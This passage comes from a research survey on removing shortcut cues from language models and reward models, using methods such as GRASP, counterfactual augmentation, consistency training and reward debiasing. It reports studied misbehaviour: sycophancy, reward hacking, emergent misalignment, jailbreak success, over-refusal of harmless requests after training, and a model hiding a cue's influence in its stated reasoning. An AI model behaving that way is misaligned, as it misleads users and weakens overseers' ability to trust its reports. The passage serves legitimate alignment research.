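| GRASP, three passes | No | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP had the fewest misaligned answers after both two and three passes, but it clearly led in the coding task only after the third. When the researchers instead projected out a direction they had found using labelled answers, misalignment returned to 3.3% after two passes.

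The last of the three experiments used real Reddit posts. Ordinary fine-tuning of a small model on mostly right-leaning financial advice raised its share of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%, while fine-tuning with GRASP raised it to 39.7%. The quality of the model's financial advice, scored out of 5, fell from 1.69 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP.

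Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly meet their conditions, but the classic NLI cues probably don't. A negation word affects only the examples that contain it, and several cues compete, so one pattern won't necessarily dominate the update. If the strongest pattern is part of the task rather than a shortcut, GRASP will remove it. Although developers don't have to name the shortcut beforehand, someone should check what the method has found.

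### Averaging over edited inputs

Developers who can't retrain a model can change its input instead. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of doing this for cues whose possible values are known, such as gender in a biography.

1. Rewrite the biography once for each gender, changing only names, pronouns and similar details.
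2. Ask the model for its prediction on each version.
3. Take a weighted average of the predictions.

In symbols, if M is the model and τ(x, s) is text x edited to have cue value s, the prediction is

f(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) M(τ(x, s)).

The original gender no longer affects the result, provided that the weights don't depend on it. The choice of weights still matters, because each prediction contains the shortcut. Under Matton and colleagues' assumptions, the model's log-odds for an edited text equal the log-odds from the relevant content plus

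λ(s) = log [P(s | y = 1) / P(s | y = 0)],

where the probabilities come from the training data.

Suppose that 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals in the training data are men, and that the two jobs are equally common. The job details in one biography imply an 80% chance that its subject is an attorney. The model would put that chance at 98.7% for the male version and 17.4% for the female version. The unweighted average is 58%, which is too low. The correct weights are the probabilities of each gender given the job details. The weight for the male version is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, which makes the weighted average 80%.

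Equal weights still rank the biographies in the right order, so they may be good enough for choosing the most likely attorneys. To get accurate probabilities, Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability that the model assigns to each edited text. This requires the model's text probabilities to match the training data and the edits to be equally natural. A procedure called Select-CTTA uses unlabelled test examples to check for signs that these conditions fail. It uses equal weights if it finds any, or if the cue has little effect.

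They tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. One was to distinguish attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the cue. The other was to judge maths solutions that came with a user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". In training, one cue value appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other, and the test data reversed this link. The table gives the average AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

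| Method | Maths, trained on text and label | Jobs, trained on text and label | Maths, trained on label only | Jobs, trained on label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

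Without edits, the fine-tuned models relied on the cue so heavily that they ranked most pairs of examples in the wrong order. Select-CTTA nearly matched fine-tuning on balanced data in the jobs task. In the maths task, it did slightly better than balanced fine-tuning on one version and clearly worse on the other. The estimated weights worked better than equal weights only for models that had also trained on the text. The theory predicts this, because a model trained only on labels doesn't learn how common each kind of text is.

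Averaging also helped models that had not been fine-tuned. On maths, the user's opinion misled them almost as badly as it misled the fine-tuned models, and Select-CTTA raised their AUROC from 0.113 to 0.609. On jobs, it raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.762 to 0.792.

These tests favour the method because the researchers had inserted the opinions themselves, so a simple rule could replace them, and Claude Opus edited the biographies. Each answer also requires one query per cue value. The most important restriction is that an editor must be able to change the cue without changing the right answer. That is possible for a user's opinion and often for gender, but removing "not" from an NLI hypothesis usually changes the label.

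## Consistency training and transfer to new wordings

Consistency training fine-tunes a model to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue. It uses the same kind of edit as averaging over edited inputs, but averaging leaves the model unchanged and takes several queries per answer, while the trained model needs only one. Most of the experiments target sycophancy. They are also the most direct tests of whether training against one cue carries over to rewordings of that cue and to other kinds of cue.

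### How bias-augmented consistency training works

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. The method has three steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without any cue, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a sentence to the question that suggests a randomly chosen option.
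3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the altered question.

In one example, GPT-3.5 answers a question about an oil spill. Without a cue, it reasons that spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants, and chooses A. When the prompt favours B, it argues that oil can break down and add nutrients. A training pair for this question would look like this:

| Prompt | Response to learn |
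|---|---|
| The oil spill question, plus "I think the answer is (B) but I'm curious to hear what you think" | The model's own earlier reasoning that spills reduce nutrients, ending in answer A |

Because the training target is the model's own answer, developers don't need to know whether A is correct and can use questions that are too hard for them to mark. But BCT can't fix errors that the model makes without the cue, because a wrong answer in step 1 becomes the target. Training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions with a misleading suggestion from 48.0% to 59.0%, close to the 59.4% that the trained model scored without a cue.

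Because step 2 chooses the suggestion at random, it is right no more often than a guess, about a quarter of the time with four options, so the model can't improve its accuracy by following or avoiding it. If the suggestion were always wrong, the model could learn a new shortcut, rejecting whatever the user proposes.

### Transfer to eight other cues

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 pairs with this one kind of cue, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. They tested the model on different datasets, with the trained cue and eight others. They also gave a control model the same amount of fine-tuning on its own answers to questions without cues.

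For most cues, the biased-reasoning rate is how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the cue pointed to it. GPT-3.5 chose that option 12.5% of the time without a cue and 35.5% of the time when the user suggested it, so its rate was 23%. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, the rate is how often the model changed its answer. The last column is the rate after BCT divided by the original rate.

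| Cue | Original | Control | BCT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% | 0.14 |
| Solved example repeats the question with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% | 0.29 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% | 0.34 |
| Black squares mark the right answers in solved examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% | 0.41 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% | 0.42 |
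| Solved examples reward judging a bet by its outcome (hindsight) | 34% | 33% | 25% | 0.73 |
| Model must explain a wrong answer attributed to it (post hoc) | 33% | 32% | 25% | 0.74 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% | 0.89 |
| Order of two answers that the model compares | 51% | 48% | 49% | 0.95 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% | 0.63 |

BCT clearly reduced reliance on other kinds of cues too, but by much less than on the trained cue. Reliance on these other cues fell by 37% on average, but this includes the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. Compared with the control, the reduction was about 29%.

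Similarity to the trained cue doesn't explain which cues improved. The ratio was 0.41 for the black squares, which involve no opinion, and 0.74 for the post hoc cue, which names an answer. Chua and colleagues suggest that arguments are harder to resist because the model copies their flawed steps, and that answer order is hard to train against because there is no text to ignore. BCT also needs a version of the prompt without the cue, which is impossible for answer order because two answers always have to appear in some order.

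Transfer to new cues can depend on the model. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two models to resist arguments for wrong options, then tested them on five other cues. BCT reduced average reliance on those cues in Llama 3.1 8B but not in GPT-OSS-20B, where reliance on the post hoc cue increased significantly.

### One wording or many

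Chua and colleagues' training data contained 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and a negated version, and the suggestion's position in the prompt varied. When they trained with only one version, the average ratio on the other cues rose from 0.63 to 0.80. The control's ratio was 0.88, so only about a third of BCT's advantage over the control remained. Narrow training data limited transfer here, much as narrow edits did in NLI.

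The evidence on rewordings of the trained cue is less direct, because the ratio of 0.14 measures transfer to new questions rather than to wordings held out of training. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this more closely in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They took models that had undergone inoculation prompting, which can still misbehave when a user restores the training prompt, and trained them to respond to that prompt as they did without it. Misaligned answers fell to near zero with the original prompt and also declined with paraphrases and indirect versions of it.

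Training on a single wording sometimes transfers to other wordings. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes training 12 models, with one prompt template, to produce random numbers from a stated distribution. All 12 kept the improvement when the prompt was reworded. The skill may transfer because a model has to read the prompt to learn it, whereas a model trained against a cue can learn to ignore one phrase.

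BCT trained GPT-3.5 to ignore a user's suggestion, but it did not make the model's answers more consistent when the question, rather than the cue, was reworded. Chua and colleagues wrote ten versions of each of 600 questions and measured the entropy of each question's ten answers, which is 0 bits if all ten agree and 1.16 bits if they split seven, two and one. The average was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after BCT, the same as the control.

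This sensitivity persists in newer models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing changes many individual answers but only modestly affects overall accuracy. Training on paraphrases can help. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on varied paraphrases improved its robustness to rewording on two datasets, including when other models had written the test paraphrases.

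### Synthetic data against sycophancy

An earlier method trains on correct answers instead of the model's own. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, built true and false claims from 17 labelled datasets, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. A fictional professor agrees or disagrees with each claim at random, and the model learns to give the correct answer either way. In the training data,

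P(claim is true | user agrees) = P(claim is true | user disagrees) = ½,

so the opinion doesn't help to predict the answer.

Wei and colleagues removed claims from the training data that the model got wrong when the prompt didn't include a user's opinion. They reasoned that a model can't learn that truth is independent of the user's view if it doesn't know what is true. Without this filter, the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM model behaved erratically after training. BCT keeps such questions and trains the model to give the same wrong answer with and without the cue.

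Fine-tuning on these examples made four sizes of Flan-PaLM 4.7 to 10.0 percentage points less likely to repeat the user's view on questions without a correct answer. It also made the larger models almost perfect at rejecting obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when the user endorsed them. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, instead began to agree with every false sum. The test contained only false sums, so a model that had learned always to disagree would also have scored 100%.

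All the training examples used one template, filled in with different names, claims and opinions. The largest improvements came on the sums and on a survey about language technology, whose prompts resemble the template. Improvements were smaller on philosophy and politics questions, which use different wording. The training therefore transferred to new wordings to some extent, but these tests also differ in subject, so wording may not fully explain why some improvements were smaller.

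### Matching activations instead of answers

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with activation consistency training (ACT). ACT trains the model's internal activations on the prompt with the cue, h(x), to match the original model's activations on the clean prompt, h₀(x₀). It minimises the average of

‖h(x) − h₀(x₀)‖²

over all layers and over the text that both prompts share at the end.

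The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

| Model | Original | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The two methods worked about equally well, and accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions changed by at most 2.5 points. Training each model on its own answers was important. Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5.

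These results extend BCT to newer models but provide little evidence that it generalizes to other kinds of cues, because the sycophancy tests used the same kind of cue as the training. Irpan and colleagues describe training data in which the user always prefers a wrong answer, and they report no test of whether the models still accept correct suggestions.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) trains models with a reinforcement learning method that makes the cue uninformative, then tests them on cues that favor the correct answer. When an expert endorsed the correct answer, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 84.7% before training to 89.3% after, so the model had not learned to reject every endorsement.

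Gautam and colleagues found broader transfer between kinds of failure. BCT on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests, also reduced sycophancy. Training against sycophancy by matching activations in the model's feed-forward layers also improved resistance to jailbreaks. But every method that matched internal states made Gemma 3 27B worse at handling repeated rejection by a user, while BCT almost eliminated its frustrated replies.

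Transfer may also fail between different behaviours called "sycophancy". *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) summarises research showing that models represent agreement with a user and flattery along independent directions. Training against agreement may therefore have little effect on flattery, which a model can also learn from its reward model.

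### Side effects

Consistency training can make a model worse at following instructions that look like mistakes. Chua and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on tasks that mostly require this, such as copying text without correcting its errors. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), compared with 49.5% for the control. They suggest that the model had begun to ignore instructions that seemed misleading. However, on the copying task, BCT scored only 0.9 points below the control.

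The drawback of BCT was clearer when Irpan and colleagues used it against jailbreaks. On one test, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 89.5% to 77.9% on one set and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. Both sets contain requests that look harmful, so the drop would be smaller in everyday use. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of acceptable requests to the training data would also make the drop smaller. With ACT, the model answered more of the harmless requests in both sets than it did with BCT, but 52.2% of the attacks still succeeded.

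BCT can also make the remaining influence of a cue harder to notice. Imran and colleagues found that when a cue had changed the model's answer, both of their models mentioned the cue less often after BCT, including for cues that the training had not covered. The saved responses never mention a cue because their prompts didn't contain one, so BCT penalises mentioning a cue as well as following it.

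Their alternative, rate matching, rewards only the choice of answer. Let p be the share of sampled responses that follow the cue, p₀ the share that give the same answer without it, and T equal 1 if a particular response follows the cue and 0 otherwise. The reward is

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p).

If p is 40% and p₀ is 5%, a response that follows the cue gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14, regardless of what the model writes about the cue in its reasoning. Rate matching reduced reliance on untrained cues in both Llama and GPT-OSS, and in Llama it did so as much as BCT. The models mostly kept mentioning the cue, although GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less often. Training needed only 64 questions, but 256 sampled responses for each.

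A more serious risk is that the model already behaves badly without a cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models to misbehave in four ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows the average change in the misbehaviour rate, in percentage points, for BCT and ACT. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In the shortcut test, words such as "ambiance" predicted a restaurant's rating in the training data, and the test data reversed the link.

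| Misbehaviour | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on a shortcut | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

ACT's increase in sycophancy is statistically significant, but BCT's increase and both shortcut results are not. Africa and Mani explain the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results by noting that their own models were already sycophantic before the training, so the clean responses often contained the behaviour that the training was supposed to remove. Across the consistency methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the versions already trained as assistants.

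They also found that compliance with harmful requests increased, though the training had not targeted it. The average score on a test of such compliance, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Developers who measured only sycophancy or reward hacking would have missed this change. At most 80 of the runs used BCT or ACT, and most of the others trained models on answers that the models had generated and then selected, scored or revised. They also compared only scores before and after training, so fine-tuning of any kind might have caused some of the increase.

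## Debiasing reward models

Chat models can also pick up flattery and other cues from the reward model that scores their answers during training. To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and record which answer people preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where x is the question, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

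A reward model can reduce this loss by using any feature that tends to differ between preferred and rejected answers. Length is one such feature, because annotators are often told to choose the more informative answer, and informative answers tend to be longer (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*). *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a cue can become linked to preference. Preferred answers may have it more often, as when annotators like bullet points, or it may accompany a real quality, as when knowledgeable answers contain more jargon. Both depend on the source of the data, so collecting more pairs from it does not remove the cue.

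### Adding one cue at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models for five cues: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (touching on many points without giving details). They used 100 questions per cue and made pairs of answers to them.

1. GPT-4o answers the question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to add the cue, for instance by using technical terms.
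3. GPT-4o rewrites the new version to take the cue out again.

The test compares the answers from steps 2 and 3. GPT-4o has rewritten both, so rewriting itself should not favour either. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

*Skew* is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the cue higher. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the reward model's ranking differs from the human majority's. Suppose the human majority prefers the version with jargon in two of ten pairs, and a reward model scores that version higher in two different pairs. The model's skew matches the human rate of 20%, but its miscalibration is 40%.

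The four reward models were all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. On average, they preferred the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They preferred the response with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. Across all five cues, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs.

Some of these preferences have a visible source in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, far more often than people did in the controlled pairs. Jargon may accompany better content in ordinary answers, an advantage that the controlled pairs largely remove.

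Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither answer had a given cue, then had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected answer without changing the label. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each cue. For the structure and jargon cues, they also added some ordinary examples. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Cue | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
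|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The clear improvements were on vagueness and jargon. For length, the reward models chose the longer answer less often but became little better at predicting when people would prefer it. GPT-4o produced the cues in both the training and test pairs from the same instructions, so the gains may be smaller for jargon or vagueness in other writing.

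Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models already preferred structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. Lowering those rates moved the models further from human judgement. Both increases could also be due to chance, since their intervals include zero.

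The design of the training pairs makes overcorrection likely. The rejected answer was already worse before GPT-4o added the cue, so the pair does not show that the cue is irrelevant. The cue appears only in losing answers across the added pairs, so a reward model can learn to penalise it. One-sided counterexamples had a similar effect on BERT, which learned to reject every passive sentence.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, avoid this problem by matching the lengths of the two answers. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. They rewrite A to the length of B without changing its meaning. If the reward model now tends to prefer B, they conclude that length had decided the original comparison, and they add the matched pair to the training data with B as the winner. They also add pairs of answers of equal length in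 which one has worse content. Length cannot predict the winner in either kind of pair, so training on them does not teach the reward model to favour short answers. The weakness is that B's new label comes from the reward model's own changed preference, which may be wrong for other reasons.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned reward models to correct for length, jargon and vagueness together. Skew fell to 45.2% for length, about 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness. Correcting for several cues at once is a sensible precaution because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues, a language model trained on a reward corrected for one cue may come to rely on another.

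### Crome and answers to the wrong question

These methods need a list of cues. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, which instead starts from a list of real qualities, such as factual accuracy and relevance. A language model proposes the qualities and then writes two kinds of training pair.

- In a *causal pair*, one answer is a rewrite of the other that improves or damages a single quality. The better version wins.
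- In a *neutral pair*, two existing answers appear under an unrelated question, and the label is a tie.

Suppose one answer about the benefits of exercise is a short paragraph and another is a long bulleted list. Crome might pair both with a question about resetting a router, which neither answers, and label them a tie. If the reward model scores the list higher, it must be relying on something other than how well the answer addresses the question, such as length, formatting or tone. The tie label discourages reliance on any of these, so nobody has to identify which one is responsible.

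For a difference in scores Δ, the loss on a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest when Δ is zero. Its gradient is ½ tanh(Δ/2). A two-point preference for the list therefore produces a gradient of 0.38, while equal scores produce none. Moya and colleagues analysed the same loss in direct preference optimization and concluded that a tie teaches the model nothing if it already scores the two answers equally. In their experiments, well-chosen ties reduced reliance on shortcuts about as much as a larger number of random ones. One of their selection rules simply takes the ties with the largest score differences.

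Unrelated questions probably do not expose every cue. An opening such as "You're absolutely right" is still visible under a question about routers, but agreement with the user's opinion can no longer be seen once the question that stated the opinion is replaced. A reward model could pass the neutral pairs and still reward that kind of agreement.

Srivastava and colleagues used their method, Crome, to train reward models on the preference dataset UltraFeedback, with extra pairs written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds neutral pairs. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models based on Gemma 2 9B that compare two answers directly.

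| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome also averaged higher than RRM in the other five comparisons, which used different base models or scored each answer separately. The gains came mainly from safety and reasoning. Crome did slightly worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six comparisons, and worse on hard chat in three.

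Some of the improvement depends on which model writes the pairs. When the open model Gemma 3 27B wrote them instead of Gemini, Crome averaged 85.2% and its lead over RRM halved.

A second benchmark, reWordBench, alters the text without changing its meaning, for instance by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code. Crome did best on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. Its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, while RRM's was 21.5% lower. These figures imply that most of Crome's lead on the altered text came from its higher accuracy on the original text, and only a small part from being less sensitive to the alterations.

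Every version of Crome with neutral pairs (ties) beat a version with causal pairs alone. Neutral pairs that used unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from neutral pairs in which a language model rewrites the rejected answer so that its content matches the preferred one.

### Product of experts for length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) adapted product of experts to reward models in *Loose lips sink ships*. Their main model had 7 billion parameters, and their bias-only model had 560 million and trained at a higher learning rate. They trained the two together on preference pairs, then discarded the bias-only model and used the main model's scores as the reward.

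With preference pairs, multiplying the two models' probabilities is equivalent to adding their score differences:

p̂ = σ(Δ_main + Δ_bias).

As in classification, if the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate, the pairs that follow the cue and those that go against it cancel out, so the main model learns no general preference for length. This describes the principle, but the formula Shen and colleagues give multiplies the scores themselves.

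Their bias-only model, unlike a hypothesis-only classifier, receives the whole answer, with random noise added to the word representations to obscure the meaning while leaving the length intact. Some evidence suggests that such a model learns more than length. In a separate test, its accuracy rose from 56.4% with 560 million parameters to 66.7% with 7.1 billion. Length does not predict better in a larger model, so the larger versions must have used other information. Training would then push the main model less strongly to learn that information.

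The correction modestly reduced the correlation between reward and length, from 0.39 to 0.30 for one base model, from 0.28 to 0.22 for another and from 0.18 to 0.15 for a third. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces length bias without necessarily eliminating it. Training with the ordinary reward increased the average length of one model's answers from 513 to 689, while training with the corrected reward increased it only to 586. Human judges gave the corrected version a win rate of 57.5% against the ordinary one, counting ties as half a win.

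A classifier that gives slightly too much weight to a cue makes some wrong predictions, but a language model trained on a reward with the same flaw can produce more and more of that cue. A small remaining preference for length may therefore have a larger effect than one would expect from the correlation between length and reward.

### Separating the cue from the rest of the score

Other methods change what information the score can depend on. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the conditions that Veitch and colleagues derived for invariant predictors. It penalizes the reward model when the distribution of scores differs between answers with different values of a named cue.

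In one experiment, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. A language model trained on the ordinary reward gave sycophantic responses to 92.7% of test prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6% when computed over all answers together, and to 19.8% when computed separately for preferred and rejected answers. The theory would predict this difference, because the researchers placed the phrase according to the label, and in such cases the overall penalty penalizes even a perfect predictor.

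*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to debias a reward model without specifying the shortcut in advance. The method splits the model's representation of an answer into two parts, computes the score from only one, and trains the other to contain nothing that predicts preferences. The paper reports less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. However, length predicts preferences in the training data, so the objective favors keeping length in the part that determines the score. Crome, by contrast, adds outside information about which qualities matter through the language model that writes its pairs.

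### When a longer answer is better

The goal of removing a cue is clearest when the cue has no value, like a planted phrase, but length can have value. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes ask for more detail. A reward model with no correlation between score and length could therefore be worse than one with a small positive correlation.

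Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured the drawbacks of two existing corrections for length bias. One balances the lengths in the training data. The other, ODIN, learns separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score. Bu and colleagues divided their test pairs into "length-sensitive" pairs, where annotators had preferred the longer answer, and "length-neutral" pairs.

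| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, length-sensitive | Errors, length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% |

Part of the large rise in errors on length-sensitive pairs is unavoidable, because any reward model that favours length less will misjudge some pairs that the longer answer won. Overall accuracy is a better measure of overcorrection, and it fell by three to four points with both corrections.

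The adaptive method in the last row, which Bu and colleagues propose, keeps both scores and learns from the question how much length should count:

reward = quality score + w(question) × length score.

A request for a detailed explanation can then have a larger w than a factual question. Accuracy was one point higher than with ordinary training, although the correlation with length was close to zero. This suggests that a single correlation over all questions is a poor target, since it can be near zero even when the reward model scores longer answers higher on some questions and lower on others.

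Overcorrection also appears in widely used reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school maths problems. Each model compared an incorrect solution with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct solution equally often in both cases. An older model did better when the correct solution was verbose. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, did worse when it was verbose and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution.

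Fein and colleagues reduced both errors with the same procedure. They found the direction in the reward model's activations that separates verbose from concise correct solutions, and removed it before computing the score. This narrowed the gap between the two without lowering accuracy on concise solutions. The procedure also worked for a bias against expressions of uncertainty, but it did not work well on sycophancy, perhaps because no single direction captures sycophancy.

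Maths problems have correct answers, so it is easy to tell when a reward model has given length too much weight. For most questions, the available standard is human preference, and people can prefer the wrong thing. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, lowering a reward model's preference for sycophantic answers counted as an error whenever the human majority liked the flattery. A developer who wants a chat model to flatter users less than those users would choose might accept the resulting increase in measured miscalibration.

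## When a corrected reward pushes a model toward another cue

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, and the correction appears to have worked if the scores no longer depend on length. But a language model trained on the corrected reward writes different answers from those in the set, and other cues, such as sounding certain, may still raise its score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call this failure "reward bias substitution" in their paper of the same name. It is similar to a classifier replacing one cue with another.

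### How a correction can shift another cue

Suppose an answer has three features: length φ₁, confidence φ₂ and quality φ₃. The true reward is wφ₃, so only quality matters, but the reward model computes

R̃ = aφ₁ + bφ₂ + wφ₃.

To correct for length, developers can regress R̃ on the features over a fixed set of answers. If length gets the coefficient g₁, they subtract its contribution:

R̃′ = R̃ − g₁φ₁.

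Repeating the regression on the same answers now gives length a coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, but the correction is certain to pass this test because of how it is defined.

Training involves other answers. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, the best trained model gives answer y to question x the probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(R̃(x, y)/β).

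Training therefore makes high-scoring answers more common, along with any other features those answers tend to have. These features depend on what the starting model writes, which may differ from the fixed set.

Suppose that the three features are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, each with a variance of 1. Length has a correlation of ρ with confidence and σ with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Lamparth and colleagues derive the effect of the correction on the trained model's averages:

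change in confidence = −ρa/β, change in true reward = −σaw/β.

If shorter answers tend to be more confident, ρ is negative and correcting for length makes the model more confident. If longer answers tend to be better, σ is positive and the correction makes the answers worse.

Neither formula contains b, the weight that the reward gives to confidence, so confidence would change just as much if the reward ignored it. It changes here only because it is correlated with length. For optimisation pressure to move from length to confidence, as the paper describes, something else has to happen, such as rescaling. Developers who train with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, often rescale rewards to a standard spread. If the three features are independent and each has a weight of 1, the reward's standard deviation falls from √3 to √2 after the correction. Rescaling then multiplies the remaining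 weights by √(3/2), or about 1.22, so training pushes the model 22% further towards confidence than before.

### Five outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The classification depends on how the true reward changes between the two models and whether the average level of any other misleading cue changes.

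| True reward | Other cues unchanged | Another cue shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side shift |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

In the table, a shift in either direction counts as substitution, even if the model has not moved to a new cue. For example, a length correction that made answers less flattering and slightly worse would count.

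The outcome can also depend on which fixed set developers use to estimate the correction. For example, a length correction estimated from human preferences may have different side effects from one estimated from a language model's preferences.

### What a fixed set cannot show

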